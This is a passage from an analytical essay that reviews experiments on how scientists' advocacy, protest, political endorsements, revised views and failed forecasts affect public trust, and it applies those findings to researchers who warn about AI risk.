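| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | 3.20 |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 | 3.51 |

The credibility scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so Wilson's loss of credibility over compulsory flu shots is a *d* of roughly 0.27. It is the only clear loss in the table, and three of the eight policy calls raised Wilson's credibility. Controversy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because readers found the climate law almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots, yet Wilson lost no credibility by supporting it.

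Readers' beliefs about Wilson's motives explain more. Those who read the call for compulsory shots thought he cared less about informing and serving the public and was influenced more by his political views. Across all four topics, readers who believed he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and those who suspected he was promoting himself found him less credible. Readers who believed he wanted to persuade people did not find him less credible. This is evidence against the common view that scientists must seem neutral to be trusted, but only modest evidence, because readers who already liked Wilson may have assumed he had better motives.

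Trust also depends on what people expect from scientists. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney first told people what climate scientists usually try to do. A persuasive message then increased trust among people who expected persuasion and reduced it among people who expected information.

Scientists can also lose credibility without recommending anything. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, studied 808 Americans who read only about the dangers of one of the same four topics. American conservatives tend to worry more about marijuana and liberals more about climate change, and readers guessed Wilson's politics from the topic alone. On a five-point scale, they rated him almost half a point more conservative when he wrote about marijuana than when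 he wrote about flu or storms, and about a quarter of a point more liberal when he wrote about climate change. On average, they still thought he was a moderate.

Wilson's credibility was about half a point lower (*d* ≈ 0.4) when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu, a larger drop than when he called for compulsory flu shots. He lost no significant credibility by warning about climate change instead of severe weather. These are the fairest comparisons because his expertise was the same within each pair, public health in the first and meteorology in the second. But some readers may have doubted that marijuana is dangerous. Part of the effect was political, since seeming conservative raised Wilson's credibility among conservatives and lowered it by more among liberals.

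In the Dutch experiment with garden tiles, van Sebille and colleagues expected no difference in credibility, but readers found the advocate slightly more credible than the neutral author. He gained most on sensitivity, while ratings of his expertise and competence were about the same. People who cared a lot about climate change tended to prefer the advocate, while those who cared little tended to prefer the neutral author. The advocate's text urged readers to make their gardens greener, but they felt no more called to do so than readers of the neutral text.

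### Joining a protest

Activism is harder for an audience to accept than a recommendation, because people who agree with a cause may still dislike marches or blockades. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade at which police made arrests. In some versions, only ordinary citizens took part. In others, an environmental scientist called Alex Fraser either joined the protest or endorsed it without taking part.

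Readers trusted Fraser about equally whether he endorsed the protest or joined it, though slightly more when he joined. Dablander and colleagues found only weak evidence that joining made no difference to his credibility. The Bayes factor was 1.85, meaning that the results were 1.85 times as probable if joining made no difference as if it made some. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up about 65% confident that there was no difference. For trust in environmental scientists generally, the Bayes factor was 38.42, so the same person should end up about 97% confident that joining made no difference.

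Readers were no more opposed to drilling when Fraser endorsed the protest or took part in it, and they gave no more of a possible $100 prize to environmental groups. This may be partly because many hardly noticed him. When participants summarised the story in their own words, only 29% of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist's support or participation. Also, more than half the sample opposed new drilling, which left less room for persuasion.

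Dablander and colleagues concluded that scientists can protest without damaging their credibility. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*. They based this on two experiments in which every participant read about both an activist scientist and a non-activist scientist.

In the first study, 491 Americans compared a climate activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with a scientist who gave public lectures and interviews. They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 versus 5.65 out of 7, *d* = 0.15) and slightly more hypocritical (*d* = 0.10). They rated the two equally moral and friendly, and agreed with them to about the same extent.

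The second experiment, with 636 Americans, produced much larger losses of credibility. It compared an activist scientist who organised street protests and had been arrested for trying to block a goods train with a scientist who taught, did research and organised lectures.

| Rating | Activist | Non-activist | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of the findings (0 to 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
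| Hypocrisy (1 to 7) | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Reader's intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

Thürmer and colleagues describe the losses in their abstract as "small but reliable", but the drops in expertise and credibility in the second experiment are medium-sized by the usual standards. Participants still thought fairly well of the activist. The losses were smaller among those who leaned left, trusted science or called themselves activists, so activism did the most damage among the people an environmental campaign most needs to win over.

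Much of the disagreement between the two groups of researchers comes from what they compared. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who publicly supported it. Both had taken a side, which may already have lowered Fraser's credibility with readers. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with someone who had taken no side. Scientists quite possibly lose some credibility by supporting a protest and little more by joining it.

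Thürmer and colleagues took their description of the arrested scientist from an earlier experiment on college students, who rated the credibility of such a scientist's findings 6.11 out of 10, close to the 6.71 in the new experiment. The new experiment added a scientist who taught and did no activism, whose findings scored 8.15. Readers therefore found the arrested scientist's findings fairly credible, but much less credible than the teacher's.

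Showing each participant both scientists probably enlarged the gap. Someone who reads about a protester and a teacher one after the other can easily tell what the experiment is about, and will judge each against the other. People who see a scientist on the news rarely see a matching scientist who stayed in the laboratory. Thürmer and colleagues randomised the order of the profiles, which prevents the order from favouring either scientist but does not stop participants from comparing them. Comparing only the first profile each participant read would be a better guide to the effect of ordinary news coverage.

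The profiles also differed in other ways. In the first experiment, the activist described the research as "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics", while the other scientist claimed to speak as "a neutral expert". Few activists would introduce themselves in terms so likely to damage their credibility, which makes the loss of 0.15 look surprisingly small. In the second, the activist urged "drastic action", while the teacher openly answered questions with "evidence-based information". Alarming language may therefore account for some of the loss. These experiments are best read as comparisons of two kinds of person, one of whom sounds much more like people's usual idea of a scientist.

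The remaining disagreement is about trust in the wider field. Dablander and colleagues did include a story with no scientist in it for this question, and still found no loss of trust in environmental scientists. But they asked about all environmental scientists after a story in which Fraser played a small part, whereas Thürmer and colleagues asked about a narrow group, such as scientists who study how consumer products affect emissions, after a profile of one of its members. One person's conduct should affect opinions of a small specialty more than opinions of a whole profession. On the present evidence, an arrest may slightly lower trust in others in the scientist's specialty, but it is unlikely to do much harm to trust in science in general.

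### Taking a party's side

Political loyalty affects credibility more, and even social media posts can reveal it. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), 1,700 Americans rated the credibility of fictional academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. They rated moderate Democrats 7% less credible than politically neutral scientists, and moderate Republicans 9% less. The drop was 11% for strong Democrats and 39% for strong Republicans. Results were similar in a second sample of 2,000 people.

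These averages combine different judgments by Democrats and Republicans. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally and rated Republican ones lower, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. The penalty for speakers on the left and right therefore depends partly on the audience's political mix. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiments showed.

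An explicit endorsement is close to the top of Donner's scale. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president over Donald Trump. In the summer of 2021, Zhang tested how learning about the endorsement affected trust (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Half of the participants read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The main analysis covered 3,885 people who supported Biden or Trump. The table shows how much each group's trust changed, measured in standard deviations, the same unit as *d*.

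| Trust in | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s knowledge | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature*'s impartiality | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists' knowledge | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists' impartiality | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The drop of 0.85 is by far the largest loss in any of these experiments. Trump supporters already trusted *Nature*'s knowledge less than Biden supporters did, and the endorsement made that gap about three and a half times as wide. The endorsement also reduced some people's trust in scientists in general, but those losses were only about 15% to 25% as large as the journal's.

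The endorsement also changed what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, as the Delta variant was spreading in the United States. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the new design asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' requests did not change significantly. The requests matter more than the ratings because people sometimes express hostility in a survey without acting on it.

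The journal's endorsement persuaded almost nobody. Participants who learned of it had much the same opinions as the others about which candidate would have handled the pandemic better or made better use of science. Trump supporters thought less of the journal but did not reject every claim associated with it. Their belief in human-caused climate change did not fall significantly, even after a reminder of the endorsement.

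The loss was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. This suggests they learned something about the journal and revised their opinion of it, and were not simply annoyed by the mention of politics. It also means an organisation with a political reputation has less to lose from another political statement.

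Zhang showed people the endorsement directly, so the experiment measures the effect of learning about it. It does not measure how much trust *Nature* lost nationwide, since many people may never have heard about it. Zhang also did not survey participants again later, and the effect may have faded. People may also see a famous journal as representing science in a way that one researcher does not.

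Real events other than endorsements can divide audiences in a similar way. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey from before and after the 2017 March for Science, when scientists and their supporters held rallies across the United States. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. The average alone could have hidden both changes.

### What people say they want from scientists

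In surveys, most people support some role for scientists in policy. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found that majorities in most countries trusted scientists and wanted them to engage more in society and policymaking. Thürmer and colleagues report that 54% of people in that survey supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

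These answers need careful reading because "engagement" can mean many things. The survey described in *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* included the statement "Scientists should be more involved in the policy-making process". Someone could agree because they want scientists to answer ministers' questions, and still object when a scientist campaigns for a particular law.

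When Pew asked Americans to choose in October 2024, 51% said scientists should take an active part in public policy debates about scientific issues, and 48% said they should establish sound facts and stay out of those debates. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports that 67% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans wanted an active role. Van Sebille and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate for specific climate policies. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap between that 74% and Pew's 51%, since Pew offered staying out as a respectable alternative.

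The party gap partly reflects trust that existed before any particular scientist spoke. In a survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025, Pew Research Center found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. In the United States, people who trust science are much more likely to welcome scientists' involvement in public life. Thürmer and colleagues note that this link is weaker or reversed in some other countries, so advocacy may divide audiences there less than it does in American experiments.

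People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to their reactions. Nearly half of Americans tell pollsters that scientists should stay out of policy, yet Dr Wilson's readers barely penalised him for most of his requests. Many people may dislike advocacy in general but not mind it when they agree with the advice. Conversely, people who want scientists in public debate may be thinking of scientists who agree with them.

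### Which AI warnings carry a cost?

Scientists seem to risk little credibility when they call for action in general terms or support a measure most people like. They risk more when they back a contested remedy or get arrested, and most when they endorse a party's candidate, though an endorsement lowers their credibility mainly with one side of the audience. Applying this to AI requires some guesswork, because Dr Wilson was unknown and readers encountered him only once, while many people have heard Hinton warn about AI for years.

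The 2023 extinction statement and the 2015 letter, which asked for more research, are closest to Wilson's call for action without a named policy. People probably lost little credibility by signing them, and the organisers' decision to leave policies out of the 2023 statement looks sensible given these results. The 2026 employees' appeal is a little more specific, but it asked for work on ways to slow AI down rather than for a slowdown.

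Hinton's call for independent evaluators to test models is more like Wilson's call for limits on coal plants. It is specific, but the Quinnipiac poll on independent safety standards suggests it is also popular. Researchers who testify for such rules probably lose little credibility with the general public, whatever the companies think of them.

The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence carry more risk to their signatories' credibility. Both name a restrictive remedy that prominent people in the field oppose, which makes them more like proposals for compulsory flu shots or nuclear plants. But in these experiments the audience's opinion of the remedy is what matters, and many voters may like a ban more than AI companies do. Beall and colleagues' result for climate change also shows that a scientist can support a controversial law without losing credibility.

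The credibility losses that Thürmer and colleagues found apply mainly to researchers who protest, not to those who sign letters or testify. A researcher arrested outside an AI company's office would most closely match their second experiment. An AI researcher who endorsed a presidential candidate because of AI policy would most closely match *Nature*'s endorsement, though one person's endorsement would probably do less harm to the whole field.

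AI researchers have one advantage over climate scientists because the American parties have not yet clearly divided over AI, so a warning about it is weak evidence of how the speaker votes. This may not last, because concern has been rising among liberals but not among conservatives. If AI risk becomes a liberal issue, Vraga and colleagues' results suggest that even a warning with no policy attached could make a researcher seem partisan.

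AI scientists are at a disadvantage because many of them work for the companies they warn about. Even though Dr Wilson had nothing to sell, readers who suspected him of seeking personal gain trusted him less. Van Sebille and colleagues also cite evidence that climate scientists lose a great deal of credibility when people learn that their own carbon footprints are large. Researchers such as Hubinger, who says that AI may kill everyone but still works at Anthropic, could face the same charge of hypocrisy whether or not they call for a law. Hinton is less exposed to that charge because he left Google before he began to campaign.

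## What happens to trust when a scientist changes position or a forecast fails?

Scientists who warn the public for many years will probably revise some of their statements and get some predictions wrong. Either can happen without the other. Bengio revised his view in 2023, when he concluded that human-level AI might be only years away, but no date he had set for a disaster had passed. A forecaster can also hold the same view while the predicted date passes and nothing happens. Researchers have mostly studied revision by showing people a speaker who changes his mind or admits a mistake. The best evidence on failed forecasts comes from weather warnings.

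### Changing sides

Many people assume that converts are especially persuasive, and some old experiments support this. In a 1975 experiment, people thought better of a reformed alcoholic who spoke against drink than of a lifelong teetotaller. Converts might be persuasive because changing sides in public is embarrassing and so looks honest, or because the story of the change makes their arguments seem stronger.

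In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations. They showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops and later came to support them. In one video he only listed the benefits of the crops. In another he called his old beliefs myths and contrasted them with his new ones. The third was a longer version of the second, in which he also explained why he changed his mind. He had realised that his opposition to GM crops clashed with his respect for climate science, and had gone back to the research.

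People who saw either conversion video rated his arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than people who saw the plain one (*d* ≈ 0.28). They did not find him significantly more credible. The short and long conversion videos raised the argument ratings by the same amount, so hearing the reasons for his change made no difference.

This is weaker evidence against the honesty explanation than it looks. Among people who saw the plain video, 54% also said that Lynas had changed his mind, perhaps because they guessed it from the question or had heard of him. That makes any gain in credibility harder to detect. The conversion videos also raised and answered common fears about GM crops, and a speaker who had never changed his mind could have done that just as well. Viewers gave their opinions of the crops before they rated the arguments, so the opinions may have shaped the ratings.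 The effect on those opinions was small. The coefficients that Lyons and colleagues published imply a *d* of about 0.11 for the short version and 0.17 for the long one.

Lynas moved from fear to reassurance, towards the view of most scientists in the field. Hinton and Bengio became more alarmed about a technology they had helped create, and they had no settled consensus to join. Lyons and colleagues warn that a change in the opposite direction to Lynas's might have a different effect.

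### Admitting a mistake

Scientists often fear that admitting a mistake will make them look incompetent. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, tested this fear in two experiments with German speakers. In the first, 337 people read an interview with an invented psychologist who either doubted one of his old studies or insisted that it had no weaknesses. Readers rated the doubter higher on integrity and goodwill and about the same on expertise. But this comparison could not show whether doubt had raised his ratings or insistence had lowered them.

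The second experiment therefore added a version in which the psychologist did not mention doubt. The table shows the average ratings from 288 readers.

| Rating (1 to 6) | Insisted he had no doubts | Did not mention doubt | Admitted doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future findings | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

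Admitting doubts made no significant difference compared with silence. Insisting that the findings were definite lowered all three ratings by a *d* of about 0.65, a larger drop than most kinds of advocacy caused in the experiments on credibility. Readers also rated the future findings of another invented psychologist higher if he promised to adopt reforms such as sharing his data (4.31) than if he was undecided (3.76) or refused (3.46).

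Admitting an error can still damage a scientist's reputation for expertise if the error looks careless. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which a science blogger admitted to having overstated a result. Readers thought the blogger more honest and well-meaning but less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the psychologist in their own study kept his reputation for expertise because he said he now knew more about methods, whereas the blogger had slipped up and might do so again. If they are right, the reason for a change does matter, because people use it to judge whether the scientist has learned something.

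American experiments had similar results. Fickman (2026), in *Common*, describes work by the psychologist Adam Fetterman and a colleague in which people read that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a scientist's result. Readers rated the scientist higher for expertise, integrity and goodwill if the scientist replied "it looks like I was wrong" than if the scientist defended the result or declined to comment. Trust in science was about the same whatever the scientist said, so the direct comparisons don't support Fickman's claim that such admissions increase it. People who trusted the scientist more did, however, tend to trust science more. In five further studies with 2,034 people, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that people trusted a scientist more when the description emphasised intellectual humility, or awareness that one might be wrong.

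Readers had little at stake in these admissions. Most people in the German experiments were students or graduates, and they read about research on the best size for a group. Nobody had changed jobs, closed a business or stayed indoors for months because of that research.

### Projections that change in public

Much more depended on the projections of COVID-19 deaths and infections that epidemiologists made in spring 2020. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on how more than 6,000 Americans reacted to such models. In the short term, messages that played down uncertainty and stressed catastrophe won more support for science-based policy than more careful ones. Reversals in the projections could then weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19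 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, quotes Kriner's warning that alarming messages may do harm "in the long run" as new data arrive.

Trust also depends on who draws attention to a shaky projection. Support for using the models fell by 13% among people who read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, played down the value of forecasts. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, probably because people expected it.

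Scientists can limit the loss of trust by saying early on that they might be wrong. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 800 people to read an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine did not cause inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. When everyone then learned that new evidence had overturned the statement, trust fell less among those whose version had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty did no harm.

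Stedtnitz and colleagues found something similar with numerical ranges. In December 2020 they gave some of their 2,165 participants a range for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine, and this did not make them less willing to be vaccinated. When the vaccine later turned out worse than expected but still within the range, participants who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who had not. A scientist gains little by giving a falsely narrow range, because a range cannot help much if the outcome falls outside it.

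University of Waterloo researchers found that people judged experts more harshly after reading about the many changes in COVID-19 guidance. According to Lab Manager's *Reminders of Ongoing Advances in Science Instill Trust in Changing Guidance*, a general reminder that scientists expect their advice to change as evidence accumulates could raise trust instead. Together with the Lynas experiment, this suggests that a scientist gains more by preparing people for a change than by explaining it afterwards, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

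### False alarms

The effect of a failed forecast alone is harder to study, because most people hear only a few predictions from any one scientist. Weather forecasters issue thousands, so the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used American tornado warnings to study repeated false alarms. About three-quarters of the warnings ended without a tornado. In a 2009 paper, they compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other influences such as storm strength. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

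Casualty figures don't record what people were thinking, so they can't confirm the natural explanation that people who have sat through many false alarms are slower to take shelter. Joseph Trainor and colleagues later surveyed residents and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But residents' impressions of how often warnings failed did not match the actual rates. People may respond less to warnings without having consciously decided to distrust the forecaster.

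The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a 2015 laboratory experiment. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if untreated roads froze. A computer advised them, and its false alarm rate varied between groups. People made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly had no significant effect. Telling participants the probability of freezing did lead them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

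Some false alarms are the price of a sensible warning. Suppose that salt costs $1,000 and an untreated frozen road costs $6,000. Salting pays whenever the probability of ice, *p*, satisfies

*p* × 6,000 > 1,000, or *p* > 1/6.

On nights when the chance of ice is just above one in six, a good adviser will recommend salt, even though no ice will form almost five times out of six. The greater the harm compared with the cost of prevention, the more false alarms people should accept. This is a reasonable defence of warnings about AI, where the possible harm is enormous. But it is also dangerous, because anyone who predicts a large enough disaster can use it to excuse any number of failed forecasts.

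In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would misuse it. The company released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring this up when a company calls a new model dangerous. Cal Newport likewise responded to Jacob Coxon's warning by citing a former OpenAI engineer's failed prediction from 2023. Judging Coxon by someone else's prediction is unfair but probably common, because most readers will remember that "AI experts" made a prediction and forget which experts made it.

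### Warnings that prevent the harm

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, computer specialists warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals, and governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the specialists had exaggerated.

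The quiet night was poor evidence for that conclusion. If the repairs worked, little would have gone wrong whether the original danger was large or small. Systems that nobody had repaired properly are a better test. After the new year, a computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, an error that staff took months to notice.

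Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which spent much less on repairs and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the programme answered that those countries relied less on old software and had received repaired versions from international suppliers. Both arguments have some force. The fault was real and would have caused many expensive problems, but the low number of serious failures in countries that did little counts against predictions of general collapse.

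Warnings about AI could end in the same dispute. Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year applied only if developers did not slow down. If they do slow down and no superintelligence arrives, he can say that the warning worked, and critics can reply that there was never anything to prevent. They would need a comparison to settle the matter, such as a developer that ignored the warning or a test of what the unreleased systems could do.

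### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

Hinton's career advice about radiology has held up worse than his technical forecast. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of radiologists had grown by 55% since 2016, according to a *New York Times* article by Steve Lohr that May. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

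The technical forecast is harder to judge, because "better than radiologists" could mean better at finding one disease in one kind of scan or better at the whole job. Programs matched specialists on some narrow tasks fairly soon. But radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and interpret unusual cases. Hospitals also had to deal with regulators, insurers and software that worked less well on a new hospital's scans. Hinton underestimated how long it takes to turn a good program into a replacement for a profession. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar criticism of predictions about AI in general.

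Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been harmful, since many hospitals were short of them a few years later. Some students may have taken such predictions seriously. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, about one in six medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said worry about AI had put them off. The survey doesn't show that Hinton was responsible, because many others were making similar claims.

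The failure is a good reason to discount Hinton's dates for when AI will transform a particular kind of work. It is a weaker reason to dismiss his fear of losing control of AI, which depends more on what the systems can do than on how quickly hospitals buy them. His record suggests that his dates are unreliable but not always too early, since by his own account he once expected dangerously capable AI much later than he does now.

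Nobody has measured whether Hinton's radiology forecast reduced the public's trust in him. Journalists continued to seek his opinion, and in experiments, fictional scientists who made admissions like his to Lohr lost little trust.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Estimates of extinction risk are much harder to check than a claim about radiologists. Human extinction has never happened, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Forecasters can't run repeated trials, and nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast.

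Survival tells us surprisingly little about who was right. Suppose that one researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If we survive the decade, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999. The ratio is

0.9 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90.

Suppose one scientist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the date passes without one. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should still give the pessimist a 47% chance of being right. Repeated forecasts provide much stronger evidence. If one weather forecaster says every night that the chance of frost is 10%, another says 0.1%, and a hundred independent nights pass without frost, the odds that the first forecaster is right fall from even to about 1 to 34,000.

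If 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, that would not refute the 10% risk estimate that Hinton accepted, but many people would probably think it did. Hinton has partly avoided this problem by saying that his number is not a prediction, but he also gives up the main advantage of using a number, which is that others can eventually compare it with what happened.

Researchers who cannot be precise can give a range, and for ordinary facts this does little harm to trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They presented figures on subjects such as global warming and immigration with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and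 mostly when they were told in words that the true figure might be higher or lower instead of being given a numerical range.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and likewise found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of the studies, there was no clear effect in either direction. An average near zero can hide differences between audiences. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more among people who already believe what the evidence suggests. If that holds for AI, a cautious estimate may disappoint mainly people who already fear extinction.

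The evidence behind extinction estimates is thin, and the researchers who make them say so. This is a more serious weakness than the estimates' wide range. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), Schneider and colleagues found that people trusted information less, and used it less in their decisions, when they learned that the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality. Giving a reason for the poor quality did not help. Hinton made this kind of admission when he said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

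An experiment on sea-level rise is even more relevant, because it concerned predictions about the future. Lauren Howe, the Stanford psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that Americans trusted scientists more when a prediction included both a best case and a worst case. PreventionWeb quotes Howe as thinking the public might recognise that "the study of the future has to involve uncertainty". But the gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. Hinton gives a range of 10% to 20%, which resembles the format that increased trust, but he adds a caveat like the one that cancelled the gain. He would still be wrong to drop the caveat, because it is true.

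Disagreement between experts adds another kind of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* and found that conflict between scientists accounted for most of the harmful effects. Numerical uncertainty, such as error ranges and probabilities, usually had neutral or positive effects. A careful range from one AI researcher therefore can't remove the doubts people feel when Yann LeCun calls the whole fear ridiculous.

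### AI researchers who change their minds

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an AI researcher becomes more alarmed or more hopeful, or when their forecast fails. The nearest evidence suggests that Hinton and Bengio lost little personal credibility by becoming more worried in 2023. Both could explain that they had learned AI was improving faster than they had expected. They might have lost more credibility by insisting that they had been right all along.

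Becoming more hopeful may be just as safe, but repeated changes could be harder to explain. Someone who saw only the headlines might think Bengio had reversed himself twice in a year, although his hopeful remarks in January 2026 do not contradict his alarm that September. The closest parallel is projections of COVID-19 deaths, where reversals sometimes reduced trust in science as a whole. An experiment on AI could compare readers' trust in three researchers who now put the risk at 10%: one who always has, one who raised the estimate from 1%, and one who lowered it from 30%.

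Christiano did roughly what the research on changing advice recommends. He called his September 2026 estimates rough, which prepared readers for the higher figure he gave in November. Calling them rough may have lowered trust in him at the time, because Schneider and colleagues found that admitting to weak evidence has that effect. He also attached dates to some of his estimates. If November 2027 arrives without superintelligence and developers have not slowed down, a listener who had been evenly split between his one-in-three estimate and a sceptic's 1% should lower the chance that Christiano was right from 50% to about 40%. That is a modest drop, and one year will not settle the argument, but a dated forecast is a fairer test than waiting to see whether everyone dies.

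## Does alarming language lead people to support action?

Most scientists who warn about AI want people to act. Hinton has asked the public to press governments for safeguards, and Bengio wants treaties. But people can trust a scientist completely and still do nothing. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to persuade people to act. Psychologists have tested hundreds of fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly about health, and a few researchers have recently begun to test ones about AI.

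### How fear is supposed to persuade

Early experiments suggested that milder warnings work better. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which they gave American high-school students lectures about tooth decay. Those who heard the mildest lecture changed their habits most. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget the message and play down the danger. Many psychologists came to expect an inverted U, in which moderate fear persuades best and strong fear drives people away.

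In 1992 Kim Witte proposed a theory, the extended parallel process model, in which the amount of fear matters less than what people think they can do about it. Someone who hears a frightening message goes through these steps:

1. They judge the threat. How bad would it be (severity), and how likely is it to happen to them (susceptibility)? If the threat seems minor or remote, they lose interest.
2. If they feel threatened, they judge efficacy. Would the recommended action work, and are they able to take it?
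3. If efficacy seems high, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If it seems low, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting the speaker.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes this as one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. The theory fits AI awkwardly because a smoker can lower their own risk by quitting, but nobody can protect only themselves from a superintelligent machine. A worried reader can vote, sign a petition or write to a politician, but these work only if many other people do the same and the government can enforce what it decides.

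The 2023 extinction statement stresses the severity of the risk but includes almost nothing about how to reduce it. Witte's theory implies that leaving out policies made the statement less likely to produce action, even if the omission protected the signatories' credibility. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence gives listeners even less to act on. Bengio usually proposes a remedy alongside his warnings, which should be more effective under Witte's theory.

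### Evidence from health campaigns

The largest test of these ideas is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier experiments. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 248 samples and 27,372 people in total. In each experiment, researchers showed one group a frightening message and the other a less frightening one or none, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

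Frightening messages worked on average, with a *d* of 0.29 (margin of error 0.22 to 0.35). If people were paired at random, the more frightened person would be closer to the message's recommendation in about 58% of pairs. The effect varied widely with the kind of message and the audience.

| Message or audience | Average effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
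| Had no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stressed severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stressed severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| University students | 0.34 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 45 |

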